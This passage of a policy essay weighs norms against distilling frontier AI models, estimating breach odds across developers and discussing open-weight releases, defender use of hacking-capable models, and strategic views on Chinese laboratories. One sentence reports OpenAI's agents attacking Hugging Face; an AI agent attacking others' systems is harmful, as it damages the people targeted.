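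A norm meant to prevent such a release has to restrain every developer that could make one. Suppose there are *n* such developers, and each independently complies with probability *p*. The chance that none breaks the norm is

$$P(\text{no breach}) = p^n$$

If ten developers each independently comply with 95% probability, the chance that all ten comply is only 60%. At 99% each, it is 90%. In most trades, 95% compliance with a norm against copying would usually count as success, but here the norm fails if even one developer breaks it.

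The risk of a breach grows over time. If the ten developers face the same choice every year for five years, the chance of no breach falls to about 8% if each has a 95% chance of complying each year, and to about 60% if each has a 99% chance. Keeping the chance of no breach at 90% over the five years would require each developer to have about a 99.8% chance of complying each year.

Developers do not decide independently. At ByteDance, researchers asked for permission to distil after competitors pulled ahead, and other laboratories may feel the same pressure. If breaches cluster but each developer's overall chance of compliance stays the same, more periods will pass with no breach. The calculation that assumes independence then overstates the chance of at least one breach in a given period.

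Not every breach is a disaster. The student model may learn nothing dangerous, its maker may keep the weights private, or an equally capable open-weight model may already exist. OpenAI used the last point to defend releasing gpt-oss, since another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of OpenAI's biology tests (OpenAI). This is a good argument for a single release, but if every developer uses it to release a model slightly better than the last, dangerous capabilities can still spread far.

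A norm can do a lot of good even if it only delays a dangerous release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Selected defenders with early access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Every extra month gives defenders more time to repair such vulnerabilities before criminals can find them with a freely available model.

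### What people gain when capabilities spread

Open-weight models make capable AI available to people who cannot afford American APIs or cannot send their data to an American company. Chan describes developers from Japan to Africa building on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. Users can adapt these models, run them privately and keep them even if the maker stops supporting them. Open-weight models may also be far cheaper, for criminals as well as legitimate users. One long run of UK AISI's hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

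Safety researchers benefit too, because some of their work requires looking inside a model. UK AISI says its Model Transparency team depends partly on access to weights. Lambert worries on Interconnects that American rules against distillation could effectively ban Chinese open-weight models and leave academics and small companies without a good substitute. He thinks it would take at least six months to build a replacement and win users for it.

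Defenders can also use an open-weight model's hacking skills. Zhipu has published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities it says it identified in 269 open-source projects (eWeek). When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks such systems can stop millions more attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can (The Next Web). Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which rarely have enough security staff to use a new tool quickly.

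Distillation through legitimate accounts can also keep the best models from belonging to only a few companies, as Sokhansanj and Garry Tan both argue.

Most of these benefits come from cheap models and open weights, and a developer can offer both without distilling a rival's model. Distillation adds to the benefits by letting more developers make good models, some of them sooner. This is useful when the models are coding assistants, but version 4 of the norm is supposed to prevent it when the models can break into a hospital's network. A rule limited to dangerous capabilities would therefore give up much less of the benefit than a ban on all unauthorised distillation.

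Lambert reports on Interconnects that Kevin Xu sees a strategic reason for frontier developers to tolerate some distillation. If Chinese laboratories rely on American models to stay near the frontier, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would help American companies for a while but might produce stronger competitors later.

This is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that a cut-off would be only a temporary setback, which implies that the laboratories do not depend heavily on distillation. Leading Chinese developers also do a great deal of their own reinforcement learning, so they already practise much of what Xu thinks distillation lets them avoid. ByteDance's reported ban on distillation is the closest thing to a test of whether developers benefit from doing without it. The company has fallen behind smaller rivals so far, but any benefit could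 take years to appear.
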